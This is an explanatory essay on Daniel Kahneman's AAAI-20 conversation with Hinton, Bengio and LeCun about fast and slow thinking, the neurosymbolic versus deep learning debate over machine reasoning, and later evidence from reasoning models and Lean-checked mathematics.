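# Daniel Kahneman's conversation with AI researchers at the AAAI-20 conference

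## The conference, the speakers and the idea of two systems

In February 2020, at the AAAI-20 artificial intelligence conference in New York, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for a recorded "fireside conversation" about human thinking and what it might mean for machines. Kahneman had won the Nobel prize in economics and written *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), a popular book that divides thinking into fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking. The other three had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel, for their work on neural networks. Francesca Rossi, a researcher at IBM, moderated. The fullest written account of the session is in *Neurosymbolic AI* by d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020). Both had worked for years on combining neural networks with logic, so they were not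 neutral in the debate they described.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which covers the whole field of AI, held the conference from 7 to 12 February at the Hilton in Midtown Manhattan. AAAI (2019) announced more than 1,500 technical presentations, 22 tutorials and 23 workshops. Synced, a technology news outlet, reported over 8,800 submissions, about a thousand more than the year before. Rossi was also the general chair of the conference, according to AAAI.

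The exact day of the fireside conversation is uncertain. AAAI's day-by-day overview has no entry for it, and AAAI's page of talks and speakers does not list Kahneman. The conversation had taken place by Wednesday 12 February, when a Twitter user called it "a must watch" in a post collected by the news site AIhub. The Turing Award session was a separate event, which the programme lists for Sunday 9 February from 5:20 to 7:20 pm. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio each spoke about their research and then took questions as a panel. Kahneman was not one of the speakers. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb name the two events separately but sum up the mood of both in a single sentence, which makes the events easy to confuse.

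AI researchers had a practical reason to listen to a psychologist. By 2020 neural networks were good at recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text, but they needed far more data than people do and often failed on inputs unlike the ones they had trained on. Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020), including Rossi, based a research proposal on this gap in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*. They argued that understanding what gives people abilities that machines still lacked, such as common sense, might let researchers build something similar into a machine. Rossi named Kahneman's theory as an inspiration for the work in an interview with a Finnish research centre, FCAI's *Europe can make sure that AI is aligned with human values* (2020).

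### Fast and slow thinking

Kahneman set out the distinction in the first chapter of his book, and Scientific American reprinted that chapter as *Of 2 Minds*. He uses System 1 for fast, automatic thinking that takes little effort and comes with no sense of control, and System 2 for step-by-step thinking that takes attention and effort.

Arithmetic shows the difference between the two systems. Most adults who see 2 + 2 think of 4 whether they want to or not. When they see 17 × 24, they know at once that it is a multiplication problem and that 123 and 12,609 are both wrong, but they could not rule out 568 without some work. To get the answer, they have to recall the method they learned at school and carry it out. They calculate that 17 × 20 is 340, keep that in memory while they calculate that 17 × 4 is 68, and add the two to get 408. The effort widens the pupils and speeds up the heart. It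 also interferes with other tasks, so Kahneman advises against trying it while turning left into dense traffic.

Both systems contribute to solving the harder problem, since the quick sense that 123 is too small comes from System 1. Kahneman thought they normally work together this way. Fast thinking keeps producing impressions and intuitions, people accept most of them with little checking, and slow thinking takes over when no answer comes to mind or when something surprising happens. Practice can also make a slow skill fast, as when people learn to read or a chess master immediately sees a strong move. The systems are therefore not divided by subject matter, since both handle arithmetic and language. Kahneman's examples of System 1 include understanding simple sentences, while checking a complicated logical argument falls under System 2.

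Kahneman took the labels from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, who had pulled together several similar older theories. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers fast decision-making in AI, cites one of these, Seymour Epstein's 1994 division between a "rational" and an "experiential" system. Stanovich and West used the distinction to explain why some people reason better than others. In their account, people differ in their capacity for slow thinking and in how readily they use it once a quick answer has come to mind.

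The same guide warns against treating the two systems as separate modules with sharp edges. Kahneman was careful about this too, knowing that his colleagues disliked sentences such as "System 2 calculates products" because they seem to explain a person's thinking by putting a smaller person inside the head. He defended such a sentence as shorthand for describing mental arithmetic as voluntary, tiring and easy to disrupt. It does not explain how anyone multiplies. This is a serious limitation for an engineer, because a description of slow thinking does not specify what kind of mechanism could do it.

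### Deep learning and symbolic AI

In 2020 AI researchers could choose between two broad families of mechanism. One of them, deep learning, trains neural networks with many layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic on the previous layer's output, using adjustable numbers called parameters, of which a large network has millions or more. The training method, called gradient descent, measures the network's error on some examples, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the error, and moves each parameter a little that way. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error, ∇L for its gradient (the slope of the error with respect to each parameter) and η for the step size. After enough repetitions, the network performs the task without anyone having written down a rule for it.

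In his Sunday talk, LeCun defined deep learning more generally as connecting modules that have adjustable parameters and training the whole by a gradient-based method, according to AIhub's *#AAAI20 Turing Award session* (2020). D'Avila Garcez and Lamb complained that LeCun's definition, for which they cite the recording of the fireside conversation, fits shallow networks just as well as deep ones.

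Symbolic AI starts from explicit facts and rules. A program might contain the rule that if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z. The rule works for any three people, including people the program has never encountered. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb give a simpler example, the function f(x) = x. A symbolic program that contains this rule returns the right number however large x is, whereas a network that has learned the function from examples may be inaccurate when x is outside the range it trained on. But a person or a learning method has to supply the rules. In the abstract AAAI published for his talk, Bengio wrote that people cannot consciously inspect much of what they know, so they cannot easily pass it on to a computer. Hardly anyone could write down how they recognise a friend's face, for example.

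D'Avila Garcez and Lamb note that AI researchers had often compared deep learning to System 1 and symbolic AI to System 2. The two of them favoured neurosymbolic AI, which combines both techniques in one system. But the comparison is only an analogy, and a neural network of the right design might also learn to think slowly. All three Turing winners were exploring that possibility on the Sunday evening.

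### The Turing Award session

Hinton spoke first and described his work on capsules. Each capsule is a small set of neurons that learns to detect one kind of shape, or one part of an object, and to work out where it is from the viewer's position. The aim is for a network to recognise an object even from a new angle. LeCun then argued for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting parts of its input from the rest, such as the missing words in a sentence. This method does not need people to label the data.

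Synced's *AAAI 2020* (2020) reports that in his talk LeCun listed two challenges besides learning from less data. One was to make reasoning compatible with gradient-based learning, and the other was to get machines to plan a complicated series of actions by splitting it into smaller tasks. He did not think anyone had a good answer to either.

Logic is hard to combine with gradient descent, which needs the error to change slightly when a parameter changes slightly so that it can work out which way to adjust the parameter. A step in a logical argument is either valid or invalid, so a small adjustment usually makes no difference until, at some point, the conclusion flips. According to AIhub, LeCun nevertheless mentioned a recent success in a closely related area, in which Guillaume Lample and François Charton had trained a transformer, a type of network common in language processing, to solve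 integrals and differential equations.

Hinton took up reasoning in the panel discussion, after the three were asked how they got on with colleagues who preferred more traditional methods. His answer suggested that they did not get on very well. He recalled that the last paper he had submitted to AAAI got the worst review of his life. The reviewer told him that he had spent seven years on an idea nobody cared about. Hinton then proposed that both camps forget the past. He said that gradient descent in very large systems of parameters was all the field had really discovered so far, and that it was amazing that it worked, so "let's see if we can learn to do reasoning like that." Synced's report presents this as a hope and does not describe a method.

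Bengio proposed at least the outline of a method in the slides of his talk, *Deep Learning for System 2 Processing* (Bengio, 2020). He put the two systems side by side, with "Current DL" (deep learning) under System 1 and "Future DL" under System 2. He most wanted System 2 to provide generalisation "out of distribution", the ability to handle situations that differ in kind from the training data. His example was driving in an unfamiliar city, which people do by recombining things they already know, even in combinations they have never met. He conceded that the deep learning of the day was "not very successful" at this.

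The main ingredient was attention, a mechanism that lets a network concentrate on a few items at a time. In the usual version every item i comes with a key kᵢ, which works like a label, and a value vᵢ, which is its content. The network produces a query q, compares it with every key, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one:

aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

The output is the weighted sum of the values, Σ aᵢvᵢ, so an item whose key fits the query well contributes most and the others contribute little. Because the weights vary smoothly, gradient descent can train the network to attend to the right items. Bengio added that if the network passes along the key with the value, the part that receives them can track which object the information came from. This is somewhat like a variable in a symbolic program.

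He connected attention with a theory from neuroscience, global workspace theory, on which a few selected items at a time enter a limited short-term memory and become available to the rest of the brain. But why would a brain have such a narrow bottleneck? Bengio's answer was what he called the consciousness prior. A prior is an assumption built into a learning system before it sees any data. This one assumes that knowledge about high-level concepts, the sort people have words for, comes in small pieces that each involve only a few concepts. Formally, the joint probability of all the concepts is proportional to a product of factors,

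P(v₁, …, vₙ) ∝ f₁(S₁) × f₂(S₂) × …

where each S is a small set of the variables, perhaps two to five of them. Bengio called this a sparse factor graph. "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" is one such piece: it makes a reliable prediction from very little information. No comparable rule links a handful of pixels in a video of the same event. If knowledge does have this form, then a mind that can hold only a few items at once loses little by it. The word "consciousness" here refers to particular functions that Bengio hoped to formalise and test, and one of his slides speaks of getting "the magic out of consciousness".

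The link to unfamiliar situations rests on the further assumption that when the world changes, the change usually starts with one or a few causes. Suppose A causes B, each can take ten values, and something alters how often the different values of A occur. A model that stores P(A) and P(B | A) has to relearn only P(A), which is nine numbers. A model that has the causation backwards and stores P(B) and P(A | B) generally has to relearn both, a total of 99 numbers. The model with the right structure therefore adapts from fewer observations. Bengio and his collaborators had used the speed of adaptation to work out which of two variables was the cause. He also showed results, including tests on Atari games, for networks made of modules that interact only occasionally, and said these networks generalised better. These were early experiments on small causal graphs and video games, and Bengio labelled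 the ideas behind them hypotheses.

He wanted to pursue the goals of symbolic AI by different means. A network would learn variables, reusable pieces of knowledge and systematic generalisation from data on a large scale, cope with uncertainty, and anchor its concepts in System 1 perception. His slide placed language in System 2, and he described System 1 as "non-linguistic". This is hard to reconcile with Kahneman's own list of automatic activities, and d'Avila Garcez and Lamb report that Kahneman disagreed with it in the fireside conversation.

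## What Kahneman said about language, symbols and machines

D'Avila Garcez and Lamb print only one direct quotation from Kahneman's side of the fireside conversation. It joins "as far as I'm concerned, System 1 certainly knows language" and "System 2 does involve certain manipulation of symbols" with an ellipsis. A reader cannot tell how far apart he said the two fragments or what question he was answering. The rest of what they report is paraphrase.

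The quoted words are probably accurate, because the authors worked from the recording, which they consulted on Vimeo in November 2020. But they give no timestamps, so anyone who wants to check a paraphrase has to watch the whole session. They were also arguing for neurosymbolic AI. Kahneman's remark about symbols helps their case a great deal, so its exact wording matters. They had little reason to distort his remark about terminology, which doesn't help their case.

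### Implicit and explicit thinking

According to d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, Kahneman said that he had not coined the terms System 1 and System 2, and that he preferred to speak of implicit and explicit thinking. He had already credited Stanovich and West with the labels in his book, so only the preference was new. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb do not report how he defined "implicit" and "explicit". Psychologists usually call a mental process implicit when a person is conscious of its result but not of the process itself, and explicit when the person can follow the process and report it.

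A native English speaker who reads "The cat that the dog chased ran up the tree" knows immediately that the cat is up the tree, even though "dog" is closer to "ran" than "cat" is. Few speakers could say how they knew, whereas someone who does a long multiplication on paper can account for every digit. Kahneman had made a similar distinction in 2017, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Daniel Kahneman*, where he said that people are aware of the results of most of their thinking but not of the process.

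To an engineer, "System 1" and "System 2" sound like two components to build and connect, whereas "implicit" and "explicit" describe how much of a process can be inspected. A network that multiplies two numbers does so implicitly if nobody can read the steps from its parameters, regardless of how many there are or how long they take. A readable list of steps also does not prove that a machine followed them. Kahneman told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that people can always give reasons for their beliefs, but that very often "they're not causes, they're explanations."

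### Language in System 1

Understanding the sentence about the cat takes no effort, and a person who hears it cannot decide not to understand it, so by Kahneman's criteria this understanding belongs to System 1. He had made the same claim at greater length a month earlier, in an interview with the AI researcher Lex Fridman (*Daniel Kahneman*, Lex Fridman Podcast). He said there that System 1 "understands language" and also "speaks for us", since he would have an idea and the words would come out without his choosing each one. This remark has the best independent support of all those that d'Avila Garcez and Lamb report.

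It conflicts directly with Bengio's description of System 1 as "non-linguistic". The obvious way to reconcile the two views is to separate understanding language from reasoning in it. Suppose someone hears that Ann is taller than Beth, that Carol is shorter than Beth and that Dan is taller than Ann, and has to say who is second tallest. Each statement is easy to understand, but putting the four people in order takes attention, and many people will repeat the names to themselves as they do it. System 1 handles understanding the statements and System 2 does the ordering, even though the ordering also uses words.

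Kahneman could have accepted this. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he connected System 2 with abilities such as imagining the future, thinking about things that have not happened and conditional thinking, which he said people could not have without language. So he also linked System 2 to language, without limiting language to System 2. Bengio could have dropped the word "non-linguistic" and kept most of his proposal, which was mainly about deliberate reasoning.

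That would still leave a disagreement about knowledge. Any English speaker understands and believes Bengio's sentence about the dropped ball without effort. If System 1 can handle that sentence, then it already uses the nameable concepts that Bengio associated with conscious thought, and relabelling a slide does not explain how it acquired them.

Kahneman's claim implies that a machine's fluency is weak evidence of reasoning. He drew this conclusion about translation programs, which he thought did a very good job even though "they really don't know what they're talking about." His claim also challenges the view that language is naturally suited to symbolic AI, with words serving as symbols and grammar as rules. In *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*, Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022) considered language processing especially suited to neurosymbolic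 methods because they took reasoning to be inseparable from language. But if Kahneman was right, people do much of their talking and listening without deliberate reasoning, and a neural network might do the same without a symbolic component.

### Symbols in System 2

Kahneman's standard example of slow thinking in the Fridman interview was 27 × 14. On paper, 4 times 7 is 28, so one writes 8 and carries 2. 4 times 2 is 8, and the carried 2 makes it 10, so the first row is 108. The second row is 27 moved one column to the left, or 270, and the rows add up to 378. Each step applies a rule to written marks according to their position, regardless of what the numbers count or whether the person has multiplied this pair before. People in AI call this manipulating symbols.

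Even here, though, most adults recall at once that 4 times 7 is 28, as they do that 2 + 2 is 4. Long multiplication therefore mixes rule-following with fast recall, which fits Kahneman's careful wording that System 2 "does involve *certain* manipulation of symbols". A machine that can multiply any two numbers has to do something equivalent to the written procedure. It could do this with an explicit program, as a pocket calculator does, or with a network that has learned to go through the steps, and Kahneman's wording is consistent with both.

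D'Avila Garcez and Lamb attribute more to Kahneman than this, though the strength of the claim varies within their paper. In one place they write that he said System 2 is "most probably" performing symbol manipulation, as Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of relying on deep learning alone, had argued. In their introduction they write that Kahneman "corroborated" the view that an explainable and trustworthy AI system needs a sound reasoning layer combined with deep learning. Near the end they go further and write that he said deep learning needs "a System 2 symbolic layer" on top of it.

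The fragment they quote is about how people think. It does not mention deep learning or layers, or recommend building anything. The point about trustworthiness is also theirs, since they report nothing that Kahneman said in the session about the risks of AI. The fragment supports the symbolic layer only if one assumes that a machine must divide up its work as people do, and that only a separate symbolic component can manipulate symbols. Many deep learning researchers would reject both assumptions, and Bengio's proposal depended on rejecting the second.

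Kahneman may have asked for a symbolic layer elsewhere in the session. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb had watched the session, and the two fragments are a small sample of what he said. But they cite the recording for the quotation and for his preference for "implicit" and "explicit", and give no citation for the sentence about the symbolic layer, so it is safest to treat that sentence as their interpretation of him.

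The question of whether symbols need separate machinery also came up in the session. Someone d'Avila Garcez and Lamb do not name asked about the beauty and value of compact symbolic formulas such as F = ma (force equals mass times acceleration) and e = mc². Bengio answered that these must have come out of someone's brain (Newton's and Einstein's). He seems to have meant that a brain is a network of neurons, so at least one kind of network can invent and use symbols.

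This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks neurons and symbols are incompatible. It does not show that networks trained by gradient descent can do the same, because they differ from brains in many ways. It also leaves out much of what makes a formula valuable. Once F = ma is on paper, anyone can rearrange it into a = F/m and apply it to an object nobody has ever weighed, by following rules and without Newton's insight. Knowing where the formula came from does not tell us what a machine needs in order to use it reliably. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb do not report what Kahneman thought of the exchange.

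### His other statements, from 2017 to 2021

Kahneman had been comparing AI with System 1 for at least three years before the conference. In *Why Daniel Kahneman Is Really Excited About AI*, Leaf (2017) reported on an informal talk Kahneman gave that January about AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that had beaten a world champion at the board game Go the previous March. Kahneman called Go "a game of intuition" and said that AI "seems to be mimicking intuitive skills in System 1". This impressed him because he thought System 1 was harder to build than System 2. He said System 2 works more on logic, which is "much easier to program".

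Later in 2017, at the Council on Foreign Relations, the journalist Alan Murray asked Kahneman whether future software for evaluating business proposals would work on the principles of System 1 or System 2. "I think, in a way, neither," Kahneman said. He expected it to be very fast, like System 1, and to learn from very large amounts of data. Separate programs would then explain its conclusions "in System 2 terms". In this design, deep learning finds the answer, and a second layer adds a reasoned argument afterwards so that people can follow it. This is far from what d'Avila Garcez and Lamb had in mind, because the second layer does none of the reasoning that leads to the answer.

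Kahneman gave the fullest statement of his views on machines in a January 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, weeks before AAAI-20. He said that deep learning was "more like a system one product than like a system two product" because it matched patterns and anticipated what would happen next, and that it could not reason. He put at least as much weight on its inability to grasp causes or represent meaning. Until researchers solved these problems, he thought, its achievements would be "marvelous and very exciting, but limited."

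In both 2017 and 2020, Kahneman thought that engineers could program logic. In the 2017 interview he called logic the easy part and recalled that early AI researchers had modelled reasoning with moderate success, but added that "reasoning by itself doesn't get you much." In 2020 he doubted that logic, or pattern matching, would amount to understanding in a machine with no contact with the world. He considered perception essential but was less sure about a body, pointing out that a completely paralysed person could still learn a great deal. He also agreed with Marcus that children learn from two or three examples where machines needed a million, and concluded that designers would have to build in some expectations about the world.

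None of this amounts to a call for symbolic AI. When Fridman described LeCun's view that neural networks would be a large part of any final answer, the reply was that this was "very likely because pattern matching is so much of what's going on". The transcript is machine-made and has no speaker labels, but the reply is almost certainly Kahneman's. If he did ask for a symbolic layer in February, he had not mentioned it in January, when Fridman gave him every opportunity to.

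In December 2020 Kahneman took part in an online event that Marcus moderated and co-organised. The organisers' page, *AI Debate 2* (2020), lists his three-minute talk as "System 1 is not non-symbolic". This title follows from what he had said in February. Words are symbols, so if System 1 knows language, it handles symbols too. This is a problem for the comparison of deep learning to System 1 and symbolic AI to System 2. It also makes a design with a neural network at the bottom and all the symbols on top a poor copy of the human mind.

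According to a viewer's blog post, *Thoughts on AI Debate 2* (2020), Kahneman also distrusted the comparison because human System 1 covers much more than the AI version, including a model of the world. Near the end of the talk, he said that the idea of two systems "may have been adopted more than it should have been". Hamilton and colleagues, who quote the remark and link to the moment in the recording, take it as a warning against relying too heavily on the analogy. Their reading is plausible because he was speaking at a debate about AI, though the sentence on its own could also refer to psychologists or the general public.

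Not everyone took Kahneman's talk about the limits of the System 1 and System 2 distinction as a warning, and people who already used the distinction could easily go on using it. *Kahneman Himself Clarifies Thinking Systems 1 and 2*, a post on the flyingpenguin blog, picked out his remarks that the two systems were "not my idea", that System 1 is what happens to a person and that System 2 is something a person does. The blogger found these remarks "very consistent with my slides". Lamb, who also spoke at the event, wrote in his closing statement on the organisers' page that combining machine learning with logical reasoning was "in line with systems 1 and 2 of Kahneman".

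Kahneman's last statement in this series is from 2021, when he and Rossi appeared on a podcast by the physics laboratory CERN. CERN's *Fast and slow AI* quotes him as finding it "difficult to imagine" why any kind of intelligent work should require humans. His earlier statements were consistent with this. In 2017 he said that an algorithm could "almost certainly" replicate the interaction of intuitive and deliberate thinking, though not exactly. In January 2020 he expected that wherever people and machines worked together, the people would be superfluous "within a fairly short time". He evidently did not regard deep learning's lack of a System 2 as a permanent limit on machines.

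Kahneman's attitude to his own vocabulary changed, although he had warned about it from the start. In 2017 he applied "System 1" to AlphaGo without qualification. By January 2020 he was calling the word "system" misleading but very useful, in February he preferred other terms, and in December he thought people had taken the idea too far. His emphasis also shifted. In 2017 he was amazed at how much of human intuition a machine could reproduce, and by the end of 2020 he was pointing out how much of it was still missing.

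## Two conclusions researchers drew about machine reasoning

D'Avila Garcez and Lamb called AAAI-20 a turning point for neurosymbolic AI. They cited the fireside conversation, an unusually large number of papers that combined neural networks with symbolic AI, a keynote on the subject by David Cox of the MIT-IBM Watson AI laboratory, and a lecture in which the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted such combinations into six types. The three Turing winners agreed that the deep learning of 2020 was weak at what Kahneman called System 2, but well over a year later they still planned to get reasoning out of neural networks themselves.

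### The argument for a symbolic component

The neurosymbolic argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Slow, deliberate thinking manipulates symbols.
2. Neural networks manipulate symbols poorly.
3. So a machine that is to think slowly needs a symbolic component as well as a network.

Kahneman's remark about System 2 supports the first premise, at least for people. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb argue mostly for the second. Their main reason concerns statements about every member of a class, written ∀x P(x), "every x has property P". To learn such a statement from examples and be certain of it, a system would have to see every x. In practice it has to assume the statement is true and revise it if a counterexample turns up. Applying the statement is then easy. A statement of the form ∃x P(x), "some x has property P", can be learned from one example, but reasoning from it is awkward because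 nobody knows which x it is about. Because learning and reasoning have opposite strengths, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb concluded that a machine should divide the work between the two.

One of their examples is the concept of ancestor. A network trained on family trees of three or four generations may fail on a tree of thirty. Two rules work for a tree of any length: a parent is an ancestor, and a parent of an ancestor is an ancestor.

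They proposed a cycle that would avoid a return to writing all the rules by hand. A network learns from data, a program extracts a compact symbolic description from the network, ordinary logic is used to draw conclusions from the description, and the results constrain the next round of training. Logic Tensor Networks, a system they favour, handles the last step by giving each logical statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The further a statement falls short of 1, the more it adds to the network's error. Gradient descent can work with degrees of truth because they change gradually. Extraction is the weak point of the cycle. The researchers concede that when a program extracts rules one layer at a time, the losses of accuracy can compound.

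Kautz's taxonomy, as d'Avila Garcez and Lamb describe it, shows how many designs count as neurosymbolic:

| Type | How the neural and symbolic parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ordinary network takes in symbols and puts out symbols | Machine translation |
| 2 | A symbolic problem solver works with a network at its core | AlphaGo, which combines networks with a tree search |
| 3 | A network and a symbolic program do different jobs and exchange results | A network detects objects and a program answers questions about them |
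| 4 | Symbolic knowledge goes into the network's training data | A network learns from equations and their solutions |
| 5 | Logical rules become penalties on the network's error | Logic Tensor Networks |
| 6 | The network itself does true symbolic reasoning | No full system in 2020 |

Types 1 and 6 have no separate symbolic component. Anyone who accepts them as neurosymbolic has given up the conclusion of the argument above, or at least broadened it so much that Bengio could agree with it.

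### The argument that networks can learn to reason

The opposing argument starts from the brain:

1. Brains reason, and brains are networks of neurons.
2. The abilities that symbolic AI aimed at depend on how a network is organised and trained, so they need no separate program.
3. Networks that represent things as lists of numbers have advantages that symbolic programs lack.
4. So researchers should extend deep learning until it can reason.

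In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), the written version of their Turing lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton illustrate the third premise with the days of the week. A symbolic program treats "Tuesday" and "Thursday" as unrelated symbols until someone supplies facts that connect them. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and these two vectors are very similar, so most of what the network learns about Tuesday carries over to Thursday. The three suspected that people reason mainly by quick analogies of this kind and that logical reasoning developed much later.

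The researchers offered less support for the second premise. They described the use of deep learning for System 2 tasks as "still in its infancy" and thought that larger networks and more data would not be enough. One of their ideas was that fast networks could guide a slow search, as they do in AlphaGo. Kautz had also used AlphaGo as an example of his Type 2, so both camps could cite it as an example of their approach.

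The lecture also lists "immediate natural language understanding" among System 1 tasks, citing Kahneman's book. On this point, at least, the laureates ended up agreeing with Kahneman rather than with Bengio's 2020 slide.

Goyal and Bengio (2020) tried to fill in the second premise in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*. An inductive bias is a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and Bengio's consciousness prior is one example. They wanted to bias networks toward solutions that still hold when circumstances change. The equation e = mc² holds whatever else happens, whereas "GDP grows by 5 per cent a year" may fit a country's figures perfectly until something disturbs its economy. A network without a bias toward the first kind of regularity will learn either. Their list of biases includes concepts that act as causes, rules that apply to many different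 objects, and short chains of cause and effect. They admitted that how to combine these in one system was an open question.

They argued that deep learning had to change "in qualitative and not just quantitative ways". They also called inductive biases "training data in disguise", since more data can make up for a missing assumption, and noted that even a good assumption may help less when the dataset is very large. This left open the possibility that scale would achieve more than they expected.

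LeCun (2022) set out his own design in a position paper on autonomous machines. It has two ways of acting, which he named Mode-1 and Mode-2 by analogy with Kahneman's systems. In Mode-1, as course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) summarise it, the machine goes straight from perception to action. In Mode-2 it proposes a series of actions, uses a learned model of the world to predict the results, and looks for the series with the lowest predicted cost. If M is the world model, s the state of the world, a an action and C the cost, the machine chooses a₀, a₁, …, aₜ to minimise

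C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₜ₊₁), where each sₖ₊₁ = M(sₖ, aₖ).

The machine then carries out the first action. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* gives the example of a machine that must drive in a nail without a hammer. It looks for something heavy and solid, works out whether the object is near enough and easy to wield, and plans how to pick it up and use it.

Mode-2 can handle only one complex task at a time. According to slides from Temple University, the machine works around this limit by training a fast module on the solutions Mode-2 has found. Mode-1 can then perform the skill directly. The chess master in Kahneman's example learned to see strong moves in much the same way.

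LeCun used "reasoning" broadly, for any process that finds a solution by satisfying constraints or minimising an objective function, with or without symbols. He therefore rejected the first premise of the neurosymbolic argument, at least for machines. Bengio mostly accepted that premise but rejected the second.

### Did the two sides converge?

The laureates' recorded statements do not support D'Avila Garcez and Lamb's report that the Turing Award session and the fireside conversation showed "a clear convergence towards integrating symbolic reasoning and deep learning". The laureates agreed with the neurosymbolic camp about what machines lacked but disagreed about how to supply it. On the Sunday, Hinton hoped that gradient descent would learn to reason, and LeCun called compatibility between the two an unsolved problem. *Deep Learning for AI* ends by crediting symbolic AI with the right goals,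 such as handling abstract variables and recombining pieces of knowledge, but the laureates say they want networks to do all this "while working with real-valued vectors".

The phrase is defensible if integration includes Kautz's Type 6. But Bengio had wanted that before the conference began, so nobody had to change position. One of the laureates may also have conceded more in the fireside conversation than d'Avila Garcez and Lamb quote, but they would probably have quoted such a concession, since it would have been their best evidence.

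Their account influenced later writers. In their survey of neurosymbolic research, *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven AI*, Wang, Yang and Wu (2022) count the conversation among the debates that revived interest in the field. They quote Kahneman's two fragments with an ellipsis in the same place as the earlier paper, so they probably took the quotation from it. They also acknowledge that researchers still disagreed about how to represent symbols in networks.

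### Adding two handwritten numbers

D'Avila Garcez and Lamb mention a network that learns to add two handwritten digits. They argue that once people know the network is adding, they would rather have a program calculate the sum exactly. Suppose the task is to add a handwritten 47 to a handwritten 85.

In the neurosymbolic design (Kautz's Type 3), a network processes each digit and outputs a probability for each of the ten possibilities. A program then takes the most likely digits and computes 47 + 85 = 132. The program adds numbers of any length without error.

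Training looks harder, because the program stands between the network and the answer. If people label only the sums, how does the network find out which digit it misread? The trick is to add up probabilities. For two single digits,

P(sum = s) = Σ P₁(a) × P₂(s − a),

where the sum runs over every digit a for which s − a is also a digit. Say the network gives the first image a 90% chance of being 3 and 10% of being 8, and the second an 80% chance of being 5 and 20% of being 6. Then the sum is 8 with probability 0.72, 9 with probability 0.18, 13 with 0.08 and 14 with 0.02. If the correct answer is 9, gradient descent raises the 0.18, mainly by moving the second reading from 5 towards 6. The rules of addition stay exact, and the network still learns from the result.

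In the other design, a single network reads the digits and writes out the steps. It writes that 7 + 5 is 12, so it puts down 2 and carries 1. Then it writes that 4 + 8 + 1 is 13, so the answer is 132. Each line becomes part of its input for the next, so it can use what it has written as a memory, as a child does on paper. Nobody has to program the procedure, and the same network can also attempt a word problem for which no program exists, but it can make a mistake at any step.

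How much this matters depends on the error rates. For example, both designs might read 99% of digits correctly, and the second might add 99.9% of columns correctly. Two 20-digit numbers have 40 digits, so the chance of reading them all correctly is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. The chance of adding all 20 columns correctly is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%. The exact program removes the smaller source of error, and both designs fail mostly because they misread a digit.

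### What reasoning models have shown

Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, follow the second design. Typically a model attempts many problems, a grader marks the answers, and training adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. This is still gradient-based learning, roughly as Hinton had hoped in 2020, but the model learns to produce a series of written symbols.

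The strongest evidence of what machines can now do this way comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results from an unreleased model. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), all experts in computer-checked proof, responded that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". Nobody could have said this of a neural network in 2020, and it is very hard to reconcile with the premise that networks manipulate symbols poorly.

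Symbolic software still had a part in the work. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs that a computer can check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, counts 722 papers in OpenAI's release, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code.

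A Lean check establishes that a proof is valid for the statement in the code, but someone has to make sure that this is the intended statement. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers when n is at least 3. It is false in Lean because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so the Lean check does not settle whether the conjecture is true.

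In this arrangement the network does the slow thinking and the symbolic program checks it. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb wanted the symbolic side to provide exactness, which Lean does, but they also expected it to do the demanding reasoning. Their first premise has held up better than the second. Writing symbols down evidently helps a machine reason, and a network can learn to write them.

Perception has proved harder to solve than the 2020 comparison suggested. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. Models had to count, for example, the mugs at the front of a picture that had no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the test, and extra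 reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks.

In 2020 the usual view was that machines had a good System 1 and no System 2. These results nearly reverse that view, because recognising what is in front of you is a standard example of System 1. One reason for caution is that the researchers kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the 73% describes known weak spots rather than models' errors in general. Another is that neither example is purely perceptual. To find the third letter of each word, a person has to go through the sign word by word, which takes attention. A model that does this easily in text may fail on the picture because its slow thinking starts from a misreading, as in the addition example.

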